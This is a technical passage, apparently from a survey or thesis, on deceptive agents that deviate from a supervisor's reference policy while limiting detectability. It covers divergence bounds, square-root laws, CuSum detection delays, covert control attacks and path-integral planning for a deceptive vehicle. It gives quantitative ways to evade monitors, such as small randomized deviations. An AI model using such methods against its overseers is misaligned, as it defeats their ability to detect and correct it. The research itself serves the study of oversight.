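In a close parallel from information theory, a sender, Alice, wants to transmit a message to Bob over a noisy channel without a warden, Willie, detecting that she is transmitting. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) prove in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* that in n uses of the channel she can send a number of bits proportional to √n while keeping the sum of Willie's two error probabilities above 1 − ε, for any chosen ε > 0. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, either Willie detects her almost surely or Bob cannot decode reliably.

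The argument has the same structure as the one for the agent, with silence in place of the reference policy. If Alice transmits with a small power P and Willie's noise has variance σ², the divergence per channel use is about P²/(4σ⁴). To keep the total divergence over n uses fixed, P must shrink as 1/√n. The information per use is proportional to P, so the total information is proportional to n/√n = √n. Bash and colleagues limit the divergence of silence from transmission. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, limit the divergence of transmission from silence, which is the agent's direction, and also find that the total grows as √n.

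*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) computes the constant for a warden who first subtracts every public signal as well as possible. If the warden's remaining noise has the same variance as the receiver's noise, a total divergence of 0.02 allows about 204 bits in a million channel uses. If it has twice that variance, the number of bits doubles.

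The law has exceptions that carry over to the agent. Wang and colleagues show that the message can grow in proportion to n if Alice can imitate silence exactly by mixing other symbols, because the divergence is then zero. The robot that can push a door with either arm can likewise collect a reward on every run without any divergence if that reward depends on which arm it uses. Ahmadi and colleagues cite work in which uncertainty about the noise, for example from a jammer, also allows Alice to send at a constant rate. By analogy, a supervisor who did not know exactly how often the robot slips might never notice a small, steady bias. Karabag and colleagues exclude this case by assuming the supervisor knows the MDP.

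Growth can also be slower than √n. Jiang, Nain and Towsley (2020), in *Covert Cycle Stealing in a Single FIFO Server*, consider a user who secretly inserts jobs on someone else's server when it is idle. Over n busy periods, the number of hidden jobs grows as √n if the hidden jobs take less than twice as long on average as the owner's, and more slowly if they take longer than that.

A square root can also appear without a limit on the total divergence. In the bandit problem that Vurankaya and colleagues study, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards, and an observer expects it to follow a standard learning algorithm, Thompson sampling. The agent's divergence is limited separately at each step, so the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps, T, but the agent can choose an option that looks inferior to the observer only about √T times. Each such choice gives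 the algorithm more evidence against the option, so the probability that an obedient agent would choose it again falls exponentially. After the deceptive agent has chosen the option N times, it can stay within the limit while choosing it again with probability proportional to 1/N, so N grows as √T.

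## Detectability when operation continues without end

In the model of Karabag and colleagues, the agent follows the reference policy once it has reached its target or can no longer reach it, and its path divergence stays finite. Many agents, such as patrols and warehouse robots, have no such end point. If they benefit from deviating now, they will usually benefit from deviating later as well.

### The divergence rate

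Each visit to a state s adds d(s), the KL divergence of a single step there, to the path divergence. If the agent returns again and again to a state where d(s) is positive, the total grows without bound, and total divergence no longer distinguishes a slight deviation from a gross one. The divergence per time step still does. This is the divergence rate:

divergence rate = lim (1/k) × (KL(A||S) over the first k steps) = Σ μ_A(s) d(s), summed over s,

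where μ_A(s) is the long-run share of its time that the agent spends in s. For example, a robot that openly goes down instead of right once every 100 steps has a divergence rate of 1.17/100 = 0.0117. After 10,000 steps, its total divergence is 117.

Finding the agent's lowest divergence rate for a required average reward is still a convex program. Long-run shares of time replace the occupation measures as variables. These shares must add up to 1, and the flow into each state must equal the flow out. The objective is convex because it is still a sum of terms u ln(u/v), with u and v linear in the variables.

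### Certain detection or perfect cover

In *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs*, Santi, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider a controller that sends commands to an actuator that may carry out different ones. The controller sees every state but not the executed actions, and learns the average reward only at the end. They assume that under every stationary policy the process settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting.

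Over an infinite time, the controller detects with certainty any stationary deviation that changes a transition probability, because the observed transition frequencies converge to their true probabilities. If a deviation changes no transition probability, the controller can never do better than guess.

An agent can therefore deviate undetectably only if different actions, or mixtures of actions, give the same probabilities for the next state. The robot that can push a door with either arm can do this by switching arms. Or suppose one action leads to room A or room B with probability one half each, while two other actions lead with certainty to A and to B respectively. An agent ordered to take the first action can instead toss a coin to choose between the other two, and the distribution of recorded states will be the same. Santi and colleagues find the most harmful deviation of this kind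 by solving a small linear program for each state. A robot in the middle of the 20-by-20 grid cannot deviate undetectably, because no mixture of three directions has the same effect as the fourth.

This result applies to stationary policies. An agent that deviates less and less over time can keep its total divergence finite, as in the square-root law, but its average gain per step then tends to zero.

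### How long detection takes

If detection is eventually certain, the agent will care about how long it takes. Wald's sequential test suits a supervisor who can decide at any time. The supervisor adds up the log-likelihood ratio as observations arrive. If the sum reaches an upper threshold, the supervisor concludes that the agent deviated, and if it reaches a lower one, that the agent obeyed. On average, each observation raises the sum by KL(A||S) if the agent deviates and lowers it by KL(S||A) if it obeys. The average number of observations needed for a decision is the average final sum divided by the average change in the sum per observation.

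In the four-state example with a task threshold of 0.2, test thresholds of about ±4.6 limit both error rates to 1%. If one ignores how far the sum overshoots a test threshold, the test takes on average about 101 runs against the deceptive agent and 123 against an obedient one. A supervisor who fixes the number of runs in advance needs about 270 for the same error rates.

Wald's test assumes that the agent either deviates from the start or never does. Quickest change detection covers an agent that obeys at first, perhaps for months, and then begins to deviate. The supervisor sets G, the shortest average time between false alarms that it will accept, and tries to minimize the delay between the start of the deviation and the alarm.

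The standard method is Page's cumulative sum (CuSum) test. The supervisor again adds up the log-likelihood ratio, but resets the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative, so that a long period of obedience builds up no credit. The alarm goes off when the sum reaches a height h. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, recount the classical results for independent observations. Moustakides proved that no other test has a shorter worst-case average delay for a given G, and Lorden proved that for large G this delay is approximately

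ln G / KL(A||S),

where the divergence is per observation.

While the agent obeys, the sum climbs from zero to the alarm threshold h before the next reset with probability at most exp(−h). False alarms are therefore at least about exp(h) steps apart on average, so a threshold of h ≈ ln G is enough to keep them about G steps apart. Once the agent deviates, the sum rises by KL(A||S) per step on average, so it reaches the threshold after about h/KL(A||S) ≈ ln G/KL(A||S) steps.

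When operation continues without end, the detection delay depends on how fast evidence normally builds up against a deviating agent. That rate is KL(A||S), the divergence the agent minimises, which gives a reason for Karabag and colleagues' choice of direction. This reason does not apply to a test on a fixed batch, where a supervisor who limits false alarms gets an exponent of KL(S||A) for missed detections, by the Chernoff–Stein lemma. That exponent describes the rare event in which a deviating agent happens to produce an obedient-looking record.

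The formula applies only when G is large. For example, an agent that makes a forbidden move once in a million steps has an infinite divergence rate. As the formula implies, its detection delay does not grow with ln G, but the delay is still a million steps.

### Deviations that shrink as false alarms become rarer

Lorden's result holds the deviation fixed while G grows. An agent that knows G can choose a smaller deviation when G is larger, and the formula then fails. For slight deviations, two more accurate formulas relate the height h to both times:

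average time to a false alarm ≈ (exp(h) − h − 1) / KL(S||A)

average detection delay ≈ (h − 1 + exp(−h)) / KL(A||S)

Ramtin and colleagues prove that long-used approximations of this kind become exact as the deviation shrinks, provided the overshoot vanishes. They verify this condition for Gaussian and exponential observations.

The table applies the formulas to a robot that operates indefinitely on a large floor. The supervisor prescribes one direction for each cell, but at each step the robot chooses a particular wrong direction with a fixed probability. Its moves go astray as in the 20-by-20 grid, and the supervisor accepts one false alarm per million steps.

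| Probability of a wrong choice | Divergence rate | Delay by Lorden's formula | Delay by the fuller formulas | Wrong choices before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 770 | 490 | 49 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 68,000 | 21,000 | 210 |
| 0.001 | 0.000002 | 6.7 million | 360,000 | 360 |

In the last row, Lorden's formula gives a delay longer than the time between false alarms, which cannot be right. The fuller formulas give 360,000 steps, about a third of that time. Ramtin and colleagues call an adversary covert if the delay in detecting it grows in proportion to G, and so stays above some fixed fraction of the time between false alarms. By the formulas above, this happens when the divergence rate shrinks at least as fast as 1/G.

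If the agent deviates even less often, it eventually makes fewer wrong choices in total, because the delay before the alarm can never be much longer than G. An agent that makes only one wrong choice in a million steps makes about one before the alarm. For this robot the maximum is about 380 wrong choices, at a rate of one in roughly 600 steps. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) contains the same kind of optimum for an adversary who adds a steady drift to a random motion, where the total damage is greatest when the drift is of order 1/√G. The robot's maximum likewise grows in proportion to √G, so a supervisor who accepts false alarms a hundred times less often allows ten times as many wrong choices.

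These calculations assume that the supervisor knows the deceptive policy and the agent knows G. *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (2026) studies the opposite arrangement, in which the party looking for a change has to probe the system while an adversary watches for the probes.

A supervisor can also limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a running score that does not tend to rise while the agents behave as expected. In one example, a pursuer follows its prey systematically, and the alarm goes off when the score passes 20. If such a score starts at 1 and never becomes negative, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 without a deviation. The expected detection time is bounded by the inverse of the average KL divergence per step. In experiments, it was proportional to the inverse square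 of the deviation's size, as expected if the divergence is proportional to that square.

### Tampering with a controller's commands

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, define an attack's detectability by its detection delay. A controller chooses an action in each state, and an attacker replaces it with another before it takes effect. The controller sees the states and remembers the actions it chose, but cannot see the replacements. Earlier work often limited how far a replacement could be from the original action. Russo and Proutiere object that such a limit does not make an attack hard to detect, because it ignores how the system responds.

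Their measure is the information rate

I = the long-run average of KL( P_attack(· | s, a) || P(· | s, a) ),

which compares the next-state distributions with and without the attack, for each state and command. The average runs over the states and commands that occur under attack. The detection delay is at least about ln G / I for large G, and the CuSum test attains this bound.

The supervisor in Russo and Proutiere's model, the controller, knows more than the one in Karabag and colleagues' model, which does not observe the individual actions that a random reference policy calls for. If the policy chooses between two roads by coin toss, the controller remembers the result of each toss, so only randomness in the environment can hide the attack.

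The attacker wants as much reward as possible while keeping I below a limit. Russo and Proutiere give two reasons why this problem is hard to solve exactly. First, they discount the attacker's future reward, whereas I is a long-run average, so the problem involves two occupation measures that must come from the same policy, and that condition is not convex. Second, they argue that the problem remains hard with an average reward because of how the divergence depends on the attack. This second reason appears to be mistaken, because I is convex when written in terms of long-run shares of time, where it has the same form as the objective in the agent's program. An upper limit on I therefore leaves a convex set of solutions, and the exact problem with an average reward is a convex program.

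Russo and Proutiere replace I with an upper bound. They take the divergence of each replacement from the original action separately and average the results, whereas I is the divergence of the mixture of replacements. By the log-sum inequality, the average is at least I. The average is linear in the occupation measures, so the problem becomes a linear program once they discount the information rate with a factor close to 1. The optimal attack is stationary and generally must randomize. A second linear program finds the lowest value of the bound at which an attacker can push the controller's average reward down to a given level. Varying that level gives a trade-off curve for the controller's policy.

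The simplification makes the bound loose. For the robot that chooses a wrong direction with probability 0.1, the bound is 0.117, but the true rate is 0.018. At a probability of 0.01, the bound is nearly sixty times too high, because it shrinks in proportion to the probability of a wrong choice, while the true rate shrinks with the square of that probability. The bound therefore leaves out most of the benefit of mixing in small deviations, and an attack designed to satisfy it is harder to detect than it needs to be and gives up some reward.

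Russo and Proutiere test the method on a shop that holds at most 35 items and has random demand averaging 6 items a day, where the controller decides how much to order each day. They compare three attacks: the randomized one from the linear program, one that limits only how far an order may change, and a deterministic one penalized for detectability. At a similar loss of performance, the randomized attack took roughly three times as long to detect as the one with limited changes.

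The deterministic attack's information rate was either zero or about 0.56, depending on the penalty. With one false alarm per 10,000 days, a rate of 0.56 corresponds to a detection delay of about 16 days.

The second example is a linear system with a two-dimensional state. The attacker minimises the information rate minus β times the squared size of the state, so a larger β gives disruption more weight. Without an attack the system is very stable, with eigenvalues of about 0.001 and 0.134 (a size of 1 or more would mean instability). An optimal attack with a finite objective value exists only for β below about 0.373. As β approaches this limit, the eigenvalues under attack approach 1 in size and the information rate rises.

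Adding Gaussian noise to the attack always improves on the best deterministic attack. When the variance v of the added noise is small, the noise increases the average squared state in proportion to v, but increases the divergence only in proportion to v².

### Limits for linear Gaussian systems

For linear systems with Gaussian noise, the trade-off has an explicit formula. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) considers a controller that estimates the state with a Kalman filter, which predicts each measurement from the earlier ones and corrects its estimate using the prediction error. An attacker can replace the control input.

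An attack is ε-stealthy if no detector that keeps the probability of missed detection below a fixed limit can make the false-alarm probability fall exponentially at a rate above ε. If long-run averages of the attacked measurements converge, the Chernoff–Stein lemma makes this equivalent to requiring that the divergence rate of the attacked measurements from the normal ones be at most ε. The divergence is again taken in the agent's direction.

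With a single measured output, an ε-stealthy attack can multiply the variance of the prediction error by at most δ, where

ε = ½ (δ − 1 − ln δ).

The divergence rate has two parts. One measures how far each prediction error departs from its distribution without an attack, and the other measures how well earlier errors predict the next one. The most damaging attack makes the errors larger but keeps them Gaussian and independent of each other, as they are without an attack. Because they stay independent, the second part is zero. Such an attack exists if the system is right-invertible, meaning roughly that suitable inputs can produce any desired outputs. Otherwise there can be a gap between the damage an attack does and this maximum, as in Bai and colleagues' example with two inputs and three outputs.

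| Error variance relative to normal (δ) | Lowest divergence rate (ε) | Full steps before the total exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0023 | 213 |
| 1.5 | 0.047 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 3 |
| 10 | 3.35 | 0 |

For small ε, the increase in variance is about 2√ε, the same square-root growth as for small deviations in an MDP. For large ε, it grows in proportion to ε. At ε = 0 the attacker can do no damage, whereas Santi and colleagues' actuator can do harm while remaining undetectable. The results differ because Bai and colleagues measure damage by errors in predicting the output, which the controller observes, while the actuator's reward can depend on actions that the controller never sees.

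Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks*, derive the lowest divergence rate at which an attacker can disturb the state of a stable one-dimensional system by a given amount. They describe signals by their power spectrum, which gives the strength of the fluctuations at each frequency. If S is the normal power of the output at some frequency and N is the power that the attack adds there, the divergence rate is the average over all frequencies of

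½ [ N/S − ln(1 + N/S) ].

For a fixed total disturbance, the divergence rate is lowest when N = ζS²/(1 − ζS), where the constant ζ sets the total. The attacker therefore adds disproportionately more power where the output already fluctuates strongly. Suppose S is 4 in one half of the frequency range and 1 in the other, and the attack adds an average power of 1. Spreading this power evenly gives a divergence rate of 0.083. The optimal attack puts about 96% of it in the noisier half, which lowers the rate to 0.023. If S is the same at all frequencies, the formula reduces to Bai and colleagues' with δ = 1 + N/S.

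Khazraei and colleagues object to ε-stealthiness because an ε-stealthy attack can stay undetected only for a bounded time, as the last column of the earlier table illustrates. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the two error probabilities add up to at least one half only while the total divergence is at most 0.5, and an attack that doubles the error variance reaches that limit after three steps. For a fixed ε above zero, "ε-stealthy" describes how quickly evidence accumulates, and in the long run the evidence becomes overwhelming.

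Khazraei and colleagues define stealth as a requirement that holds at all times, but this does not rule out serious damage. They study machines that would be unstable without their controllers. A false sensor reading can lead the controller to stop correcting properly, and the machine's instability then enlarges the error. If the attacker has a good enough estimate of the machine's state, the damage can become large even with arbitrarily strong guarantees of stealth. This amplification does not occur for an agent in an MDP that only gains reward step by step.

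### Limiting the probability of detection

*Covert Planning against Imperfect Observers* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) limits the probability of detection instead of the divergence. The agent maximises its discounted reward, but the log-likelihood ratio of the observations may exceed a given threshold with probability at most, say, 20%. The observer knows the agent's policy but sees its path only through imperfect sensors.

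Under this constraint, an agent with a memory can do better than one without. Ma and colleagues prove this with an example that has two states and two actions, "heads" and "tails". An ordinary user picks each action with probability one half. The observer sees the actions but not the states, and raises the alarm if the agent's two actions are both heads. The agent starts in state 1, where heads earns a reward of 1 and keeps the agent there, while tails earns nothing and moves it to state 2. In state 2, heads has a one-half chance of earning a reward of 1 and returning the agent to state 1.

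Suppose the probability of an alarm must not exceed 0.04. An agent with memory can always choose heads first and then choose heads again with probability 0.04, for an average reward of 1.04. A memoryless agent must choose heads with the same probability every time it is in state 1. The probability of two heads in a row is then the square of that probability, so the agent can choose heads in state 1 with probability at most 0.2. Even if it always chooses heads in state 2, its average reward is 0.64.

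When detectability is measured by the path divergence, memory gives the agent no advantage if the reference policy is stationary and the supervisor sees every state, because a given deviation adds the same amount to the divergence whatever happened before. If the probability of an alarm is limited instead, the agent's best action depends on how much suspicion it has already aroused, so it needs memory to track this.

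However, the example relies on an observer with a fixed rule. An observer who knew the memory-based policy would be more suspicious of heads followed by tails, which has probability 0.96 under that policy and 0.25 for an ordinary user. The proof therefore does not settle whether memory helps against the informed observer in the rest of the paper.

Finding the best policy with memory is intractable, so Ma and colleagues search for a good memoryless one by gradient methods, which can get stuck in a local optimum. They test it on a 10-by-10 grid with three sensors, where each move can slip to either side. The agent and the ordinary user have different goals. Without a limit on detection, the observer detects the best deterministic policy about 99% of the time. The table shows the results with a limit of 20%.

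| Probability of slipping to each side | Reward without a limit | Reward with the limit | Detection probability with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.76 | 6.3 | 16.8% |
| 0.10 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 8.9% |
| 0.15 | 4.2 | 3.47 | 8.8% |

At the lowest noise level, the agent reduces its detection probability from 99% to 16.8% by giving up only about 7% of its reward. How well it avoids detection depends on the noise level it planned for. The policy computed for a slip probability of 0.15 is detected with probability 33% when the actual slip probability is 0.05.

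These detection probabilities also apply only to one alarm threshold, a log-likelihood ratio of 3. At that threshold, an ordinary user has at most a 5% chance of setting off the alarm. An observer who accepts more false alarms could use a lower threshold and might detect the same policy much more often. A small total divergence gives the agent a weaker guarantee, but it holds for every threshold and test.

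## Weighing cost against divergence in continuous-state systems

The convex program for finite MDPs has one variable for each action in each state. A drone's position, speed and heading can take any value in a range, so the program would need infinitely many variables. *Simulator-Driven Deceptive Control via Path Integral Approach* deals with such continuous-state systems. In one of its examples, a supervisor hires a drone operator to survey an area and wants the drone to fly fast. The operator would rather fly slowly to save battery, but does not want to lose the contract.

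This agent has no target that it must reach with a given probability. It has a cost, such as energy use, that it wants to keep low. Let C be the total cost of a path over T steps, including any cost attached to the final state. The agent solves

minimise E_A[C] + λ KL(A||S) over all policies A.

As in the trade-off between reward and divergence, λ is the exchange rate, and an agent with a small λ deviates more freely.

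The supervisor in this model sees the actions as well as the states. The chain rule then gives

KL(A||S) = E_A[ Σ KL( A(·|s_t) || S(·|s_t) ) ], summed over t = 0, …, T−1,

where A(·|s) and S(·|s) are the probabilities of the actions in state s under the two policies. The environment's transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel.

### The backward recursion

Dynamic programming solves the problem from the last step backwards. Let J_t(s) be the lowest expected value of the remaining cost plus λ times the remaining divergence, for an agent in state s at time t. At the end, J_T(s) is the cost of the final state. For earlier times, let

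ρ_t(s, a) = c_t(s, a) + E[ J_{t+1}(next state) ],

where c_t(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a. This is the cost-to-go of taking a now and acting optimally afterwards. In state s, the agent has to choose action probabilities that minimise

Σ A(a|s) [ ρ_t(s, a) + λ ln( A(a|s) / S(a|s) ) ], summed over a.

(For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum.) Now define

A*(a|s) = S(a|s) exp(−ρ_t(s, a)/λ) / Z_t(s),

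where Z_t(s) is the sum of S(a|s) exp(−ρ_t(s, a)/λ) over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The same rearrangement as for the reweighting of whole paths turns the expression to be minimised into

λ KL( A(·|s) || A*(·|s) ) − λ ln Z_t(s).

The optimal policy is therefore A*, and J_t(s) = −λ ln Z_t(s). The agent multiplies each of the reference policy's action probabilities by the exponential of the negative cost-to-go divided by λ. It never takes an action that the reference policy rules out, however low its cost.

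Suppose the drone makes a single choice. The reference policy assigns probability 0.9 to "fast" and 0.1 to "slow". Flying fast has a cost of 1, and flying slowly has a cost of 0. The agent then chooses "slow" with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 exp(−1/λ)).

| λ | Probability of "slow" | Expected cost | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.073 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1.96 |

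The odds of "slow" rise by a factor of exp(1/λ), which is 1.2 for λ = 5 and 148 for λ = 0.2. As λ approaches zero, the probability that the agent flies slowly approaches 1, and the divergence approaches ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

### When the recursion becomes linear

If the dynamics are deterministic, action a in state s always leads to the same next state, F(s, a). Because Z_t(s) = exp(−J_t(s)/λ), the recursion becomes

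Z_t(s) = Σ S(a|s) exp(−c_t(s, a)/λ) Z_{t+1}(F(s, a)), summed over a.

This recursion is linear in Z, with no minimisation or logarithm left. If the next state is random, the recursion instead contains the exponential of the average of ln Z_{t+1}, which is a geometric mean over the possible next states and therefore not linear.

Using the linear formula anyway, with an ordinary average over next states, can lead to bad decisions. Suppose λ = 1 and the reference policy chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin. One action always costs 4. The other is a gamble that costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, or 5 on average. The optimal agent gambles with probability 0.27, but the linear formula raises this to 0.96 because the zero-cost outcome's weight, exp(−0) = 1, dominates the average. The resulting policy has a cost plus divergence of 5.50, compared with 4.38 for the optimal one.

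The error arises because the linear formula makes the agent act like an obedient agent whose path happened to have a low cost. Such an agent probably took a risk and got lucky, but a deceptive agent can copy only the decision to take the risk, not the luck. The tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) makes the same distinction for a closely related class of control problems, which are equivalent to exact probabilistic inference if the dynamics are deterministic, but only to an approximate form, variational inference, if they are random.

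### Linearly solvable control

A different assumption makes the recursion linear even with random transitions. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, lets the agent choose the probabilities of the next states directly. The agent pays a cost k(s) for being in state s, plus the KL divergence of its next-state distribution from that of an uncontrolled Markov chain. If the chain is the one that the reference policy produces, this is the deception problem with λ = 1, for an agent that can produce any transition probabilities it likes. (Dividing k by λ covers other values.) The solution satisfies

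z(s) = exp(−k(s)) Σ P_S(s, s') z(s'), summed over s',

where z(s) is the exponential of the negative cost-to-go. The agent moves to s' with a probability proportional to P_S(s, s') z(s'). In the gamble above, such an agent could tilt the odds of winning and pay for it in divergence.

If the agent's only cost is a fixed penalty for missing its target, z is proportional to the reweighting function g that attains the coin-flip bound. A robot that sometimes slips generally cannot produce the reweighted transitions, so the linear equation gives only a lower bound on its cost plus divergence.

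*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) illustrates the method with a fair coin that costs 1 when it lands heads. The agent does best by biasing the coin so that heads has a probability of 0.27. It could rule out heads entirely, but the added divergence would exceed the reduction in expected cost. For larger problems, the agent solves one system of linear equations, which takes about half the computation of one step of policy iteration, a standard method that usually needs several steps. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, the linear method found shortest-path lengths about five times as fast as dynamic programming.

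Todorov also uses linear problems to approximate ordinary MDPs, by solving the linear version and then taking the available action closest to the ideal one. In a machine-repair example, the resulting policy's cost was 0.9% higher than the optimal policy's, although no theoretical bound on the error exists. Todorov chooses the uncontrolled chain to fit the costs of the actions, but a deceptive agent cannot choose the chain because the reference policy fixes it.

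In continuous time, the equation is also linear if the noise enters the system through the same inputs as the control. The agent can then shift the distribution of the next state but not reshape it, and the divergence is proportional to the square of the control input. Patil and colleagues use this case to compute attacks on nonlinear systems.

In all these cases, the agent can alter every source of randomness if it accepts the corresponding KL divergence. When the dynamics are deterministic, the only randomness is in the reference policy's choice of actions, which the agent controls completely.

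### Estimating the solution from simulated paths

The recursion requires the value of J_t at every state. A grid with 100 values for each of four coordinates has 100 million states per time step, and a fifth coordinate would multiply that number by 100.

If the dynamics are linear, the reference policy is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic, the optimal policy is also Gaussian and is easy to compute exactly. Suppose the reference policy draws an action from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the cost is ½(a − 2)². With λ = 1, the agent draws from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance ½. Its mean action is halfway between the reference mean and its preferred action, 2, and its actions vary less than an obedient agent's.

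For other systems with deterministic dynamics, *Simulator-Driven Deceptive Control via Path Integral Approach* avoids the grid. Applying the linear recursion repeatedly gives

Z_t(s) = E_S[ exp(−(remaining cost)/λ) ],

an average over the paths of an obedient agent that starts in s. The agent can estimate this average by simulation. At each time step, it does the following:

1. Simulate N paths from the current state to time T under the reference policy.
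2. Give each path the weight exp(−cost/λ).
3. Draw one of the paths at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
4. Take the first action of that path, discard the rest, and start again from the new state.

This is a form of path integral control. The agent computes only its next action, not a complete policy. It needs a simulator of the system but not the system's equations, and it can run the simulations in parallel on graphics processors. As N grows, the distribution of the chosen action converges to the optimal distribution.

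With a small N, the agent deviates less than it should. For example, the drone with λ = 0.2 should fly slowly with probability 0.94. If it simulates only ten choices, there is a 35% chance that none is "slow", and then it has to fly fast. Overall, it flies slowly with probability 0.62. An agent that copies one of N simulated actions can make any action at most N times as probable as the reference policy does, so its divergence per step is at most ln N.

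### The experiment with a vehicle under fire

The paper tests the method on a simulated vehicle whose state consists of two position coordinates, speed and heading. The agent chooses the vehicle's acceleration and turning rate at each of 50 steps. The supervisor wants the vehicle to drive from the origin to a disc centred 45 units away and to inspect the area on the way. The reference policy steers towards the disc and adds Gaussian noise with variance 0.5 to both controls. The agent wants to avoid regions that are under fire, and its cost is the number of time steps it spends in them. The agent simulates 100,000 paths before every action.

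For each policy, *Simulator-Driven Deceptive Control via Path Integral Approach* reports the share of 100 paths that were safe, meaning they avoided the fire. The confidence intervals in the table are based on that sample size. The last column applies the coin-flip bound to the reported shares.

| Policy | Safe paths | 95% confidence interval | Least possible divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4% | 2–10% | 0 |
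| λ = 3 | 48% | 38–58% | 0.87 |
| λ = 2 | 62% | 52–71% | 1.35 |
| λ = 0.5 | 94% | 88–97% | 2.80 |

The rise from 4% to 48% is far larger than the sampling error, but the difference between λ = 3 and λ = 2 is only about two standard errors.

The paper does not report detection errors, but some can be calculated from these shares. Safe paths have zero cost, so the optimal policy raises their probability by the largest factor. Raising the alarm whenever a path avoids the fire is therefore a likelihood-ratio test, with a false-alarm rate of 4%. From a single path, the test misses the agent with λ = 3 in 52% of cases and the agent with λ = 0.5 in 6%. The agent with λ = 0.5 is therefore hardly deceptive if the supervisor knows what it wants to avoid.

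The paper also plots the expected log-likelihood ratio over time, on a scale that runs to 80. The ratio is higher for smaller λ, as expected, but values that large cannot be right for the optimal policy. With λ = 0.5, the policy multiplies the probability of each safe path by 0.94/0.04 = 23.5 and that of every other path by less, so no path can have a log-likelihood ratio above ln 23.5 ≈ 3.2. Even if the true share of safe paths under the reference policy were 2% rather than 4%, the limit would be only 3.9.

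The paper's method of estimating the ratio probably explains the discrepancy. At each step, the method uses the weight of the whole simulated path that the agent drew, although the agent takes only the first action. Summing these weights over 50 steps counts the later deviations many times. The printed formula also lacks a logarithm. The plot therefore supports the order of the three policies, but not how detectable they are.

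### How many simulations are enough

The convergence result does not establish how large N must be, and the paper leaves that question to future work. Two years later, *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* also leaves it to future work, except for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. For these, the required number of simulations grows only with the logarithm of the number of control inputs.

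Fiedler and Borghi (2026), in *Semi-global Convergence and Finite-Sample Error Bounds for Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, analyse a related method that takes the weighted average of the simulated controls instead of drawing one. They bound the probability that, with N samples, this average is more than a given distance from its infinite-sample limit. The bound is proportional to 1/N and inversely proportional to the average weight of a sample relative to the best possible one. A small λ makes this relative weight small, so an agent that cares little about detection needs more simulations for the same bound.

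For the vehicle, the reported shares imply an average weight of about 0.04/0.94 = 0.043 at the start when λ = 0.5. The weights of 100,000 paths then add up to about 4,300, so the first action should be close to optimal. Longer tasks are harder because fewer simulated paths stay safe. If an obedient agent avoided danger with probability 0.9 at each step, about 500 of 100,000 paths would be safe over 50 steps, but almost certainly none would be over 200. The dissertation cites a similar finding, that the variance of simple simulation estimates can grow exponentially with task length.

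Averaging the controls would not suit a deceptive agent. If the agent could pass an obstacle on either side, the average might steer it into the obstacle. Fiedler and Borghi exclude such cases by assuming a single best solution. The average also converges to a fixed action as N grows, and a fixed action has infinite divergence from a Gaussian reference policy. Drawing a single path instead keeps the randomness that the agent needs.

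### Comparison with the finite-state problem

The supervisor in this model sees the agent's actions, unlike the one in the model of Karabag and colleagues, so only randomness in the reference policy can hide the agent's deviations. If the reference policy prescribes "right" or "down" with equal probability and a robot always chooses "down", the divergence per step is 0.69. Slips in the 20-by-20 grid lowered it to 0.25, but they have no such effect when the supervisor sees the actions. In both models, the supervisor watches every step, whereas Puthumanaillam and colleagues study agents that learn to deceive a supervisor who observes them only intermittently.

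The finite-state agent chooses a probability of success and finds the smallest divergence that achieves it. The agent with a penalty chooses λ instead, and its success rate follows from that choice, so it has to try several values of λ to reach a particular rate. If the dynamics are deterministic, it can try them before it moves by simulating one batch of reference paths and reweighting the batch for each λ.

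The choice of cost also matters. The cost counts every step under fire, so some of the divergence comes from shortening the vehicle's exposure on unsafe paths. If the cost were 1 for any path that entered the fire and 0 otherwise, the vehicle could attain the coin-flip bound exactly, because it controls all the randomness. A success rate of 94% would then require a divergence of 2.80, with λ at about 0.17.

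The finite-state program allows random transitions. The backward recursion is also exact for them, but in continuous systems it is usually too large to compute. Simulation makes the problem manageable, but it requires deterministic dynamics, and for any particular N there is no general bound on how far the agent's policy is from the optimal one.

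## How a supervisor can choose a reference policy that exposes deviation

In every calculation so far, the reference policy was fixed and the agent responded to it. A supervisor who expects deception can anticipate that response when choosing the reference policy.

### The maximin problem

Karabag and colleagues formulate the supervisor's choice as

maximise over S the minimum over A of KL(A||S),

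subject to

1. Pr_A(the agent reaches its own target) ≥ ν;
2. Pr_S(an obedient agent reaches target set i) ≥ ν_i, for each of the supervisor's tasks i.

The inner minimization is the agent's convex program. The agent sees the supervisor's committed reference policy before choosing its own, so the supervisor has to plan for the agent's best response.

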